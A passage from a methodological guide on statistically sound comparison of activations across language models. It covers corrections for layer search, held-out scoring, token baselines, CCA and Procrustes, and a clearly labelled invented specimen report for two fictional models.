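Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have 1,092 pairs of layers. If two models of these depths were unrelated, about 55 pairs would still pass a 5% significance test on average. A researcher who reports only the best pair, with its own p-value, will almost always report a significant result.

Repeating the layer search within every shuffle, as You et al. did, corrects for the effect of choosing the best-scoring layers. Another option, which takes less compute, is to divide the documents into three groups and use one to fit the maps, one to choose the layers and one to compute the final score. In either case, the report should give the number of layer pairs searched.

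*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends giving a p-value alongside the calibrated score, which depends on the chosen significance level. The calibrated score also depends on the scale. A correlation of 0.50 with a chance threshold of 0.40 has a calibrated score of 0.17, but squaring both numbers first lowers it to 0.11. The p-value is the same either way. Studies of many model pairs should also correct their p-values for the number of pairs.

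#### Moving from "linearly predictable" to "same geometry"

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a linear map can predict one set of activations perfectly from another even when the linear CKA between them is arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a linear map perfectly predicts the activations of each of the two models that stored sentiment and formality at opposite scales from the other's, but their linear CKA was only 0.02.

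The reverse inference is safe when linear CKA is close to 1. The Procrustes score is then high, and because a scaled rotation is a linear map, linear prediction must also work well.

A linear regression can predict model B's activations perfectly from model A's even if the two models don't contain the same linear information. This can happen when A has coordinates that B lacks, because regression from B can't recover them. Studies that use regression should therefore report the result in both directions.

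### A specimen report

The models and all the numbers in this example are invented. Alder-1B and Birch-2B come from different families and have different tokenizers. Alder-3B is from the same family as Alder-1B and provides a reference for how well two closely related models agree.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Map classes | Any linear map (CCA); rotations and reflections (Procrustes) |
| Widths (d) | 2,048 for Alder-1B and 2,560 for Birch-2B |
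| Texts | 40,000 web documents, with ten positions from each, excluding first tokens |
| Row matching | Positions where both tokenizers end a token at the same character |
| Rows (n) | 240,000 for fitting, 80,000 for choosing layers and 80,000 for testing, split by document |
| Layers searched | Eight depths per model, or 64 pairs |
| Layers chosen | 12 of 24 in Alder-1B and 16 of 32 in Birch-2B, for the highest mean correlation on the layer-choice documents |
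| Shuffled null | 200 shuffles of whole documents, each repeating the layer search |
| Token baseline | Alder-1B's activation replaced by its average for the current token, from other documents |

The next table gives the canonical correlations at six ranks, their mean over all 2,048 pairs, and the Procrustes score. A full report would plot every correlation. The shuffled column gives the 95th percentile of the in-sample scores, and the last three columns give scores on the test documents.

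| Score | In-sample | Shuffled | Held-out | Token baseline | Alder-1B and Alder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st correlation | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10th | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 100th | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 500th | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 1,000th | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 2,048th | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
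| Procrustes | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

The first correlation is almost useless because it is 0.99 for both the unrelated families and the same-family pair, and a table of each token's average activations reaches 0.97. The 100th and 500th correlations are more informative, because there the unrelated families score far above the token baseline and clearly below the same-family pair. The 1,000th correlation is 0.36 in-sample and 0.20 held-out, so more text would be needed to know how much the models agree there.

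For each named concept, the invented study trained a probe on each model and mapped Alder-1B's probe to Birch-2B with a regression fitted on the general text. It then averaged each probe's readings over the tokens of each text and correlated the mapped probe's averages with those of Birch-2B's own probe across 1,000 new texts per concept.

| Concept | Carried probe and Birch-2B's own (95% interval) | Token baseline | Correlation with labels, Alder-1B and Birch-2B |
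|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.88 (0.87 to 0.89) | 0.85 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| Sentiment | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) | 0.58 | 0.85 and 0.87 |
| Sarcasm | 0.34 (0.28 to 0.39) | 0.21 | 0.45 and 0.50 |

The past-tense probes agree most, but largely because they respond to the same words. The sentiment probes are better evidence of agreement about context. The low score for sarcasm is hard to interpret because neither model's own probe predicts the labels well. The models might represent sarcasm differently, or the probes might be poor.

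These numbers would justify writing, "At the chosen middle layers, linear read-outs of Alder-1B and Birch-2B agree on new documents more than the current token can explain, and this agreement extends to sentiment."

They would not justify this one: "Alder-1B and Birch-2B represent concepts with the same geometry, with an alignment of 0.99."

### When a full report is too expensive

Much of the specimen takes little extra effort to report. Holding out documents means fitting on slightly less text. CCA computes all the canonical correlations at once, so reporting only the first saves no computation. Stating the map class, the widths, the number of rows and the number of layer pairs requires no extra computation either.

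Shuffling takes a lot of compute for CCA and Procrustes alignment, especially with a search over layers. Reordering one model's rows does not change either model's covariance matrix, so researchers need to compute the whitening only once per layer. Using fewer shuffles also saves compute. With 19 shuffles, a real score above all the shuffled scores has a p-value of 0.05, but the chance threshold is much less precise than with 200.

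The choice of measure also affects how many prompts and how much compute a study needs. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, the forum study of small models, ran all its experiments on a single A40 graphics card, including the permutation test and the same-family pair. Its 10,000 prompts can be enough for debiased CKA, but with that many prompts, CCA between two models of width 2,048 would have a chance level of 0.81.

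If a full report is impractical, the most important items for a claim that two models agree are a token baseline and a held-out score, with the layers chosen on documents not used for that score. Shuffling adds little once the test set is large, and it can't show how much of the agreement comes from both models being given the same text.

When claiming that two models do not agree, the most important things to report are an in-sample score from enough text and a result for another pair of models that should agree. The result for that other pair shows whether the method can detect agreement at all. Models from the same family usually share a tokenizer, so they will agree even if the procedure misaligns text between different tokenizers. Printing a few dozen matched positions from the cross-family pair and checking them by eye takes minutes and can reveal this error.

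A claim about one concept needs a test of that concept, even if the rest of the report is complete. This test can take less computation than a full alignment. For example, predicting one model's sentiment read-out from the other model's activations takes a single regression, with no search over pairs of directions. The held-out correlation of that regression bears directly on a claim about sentiment.
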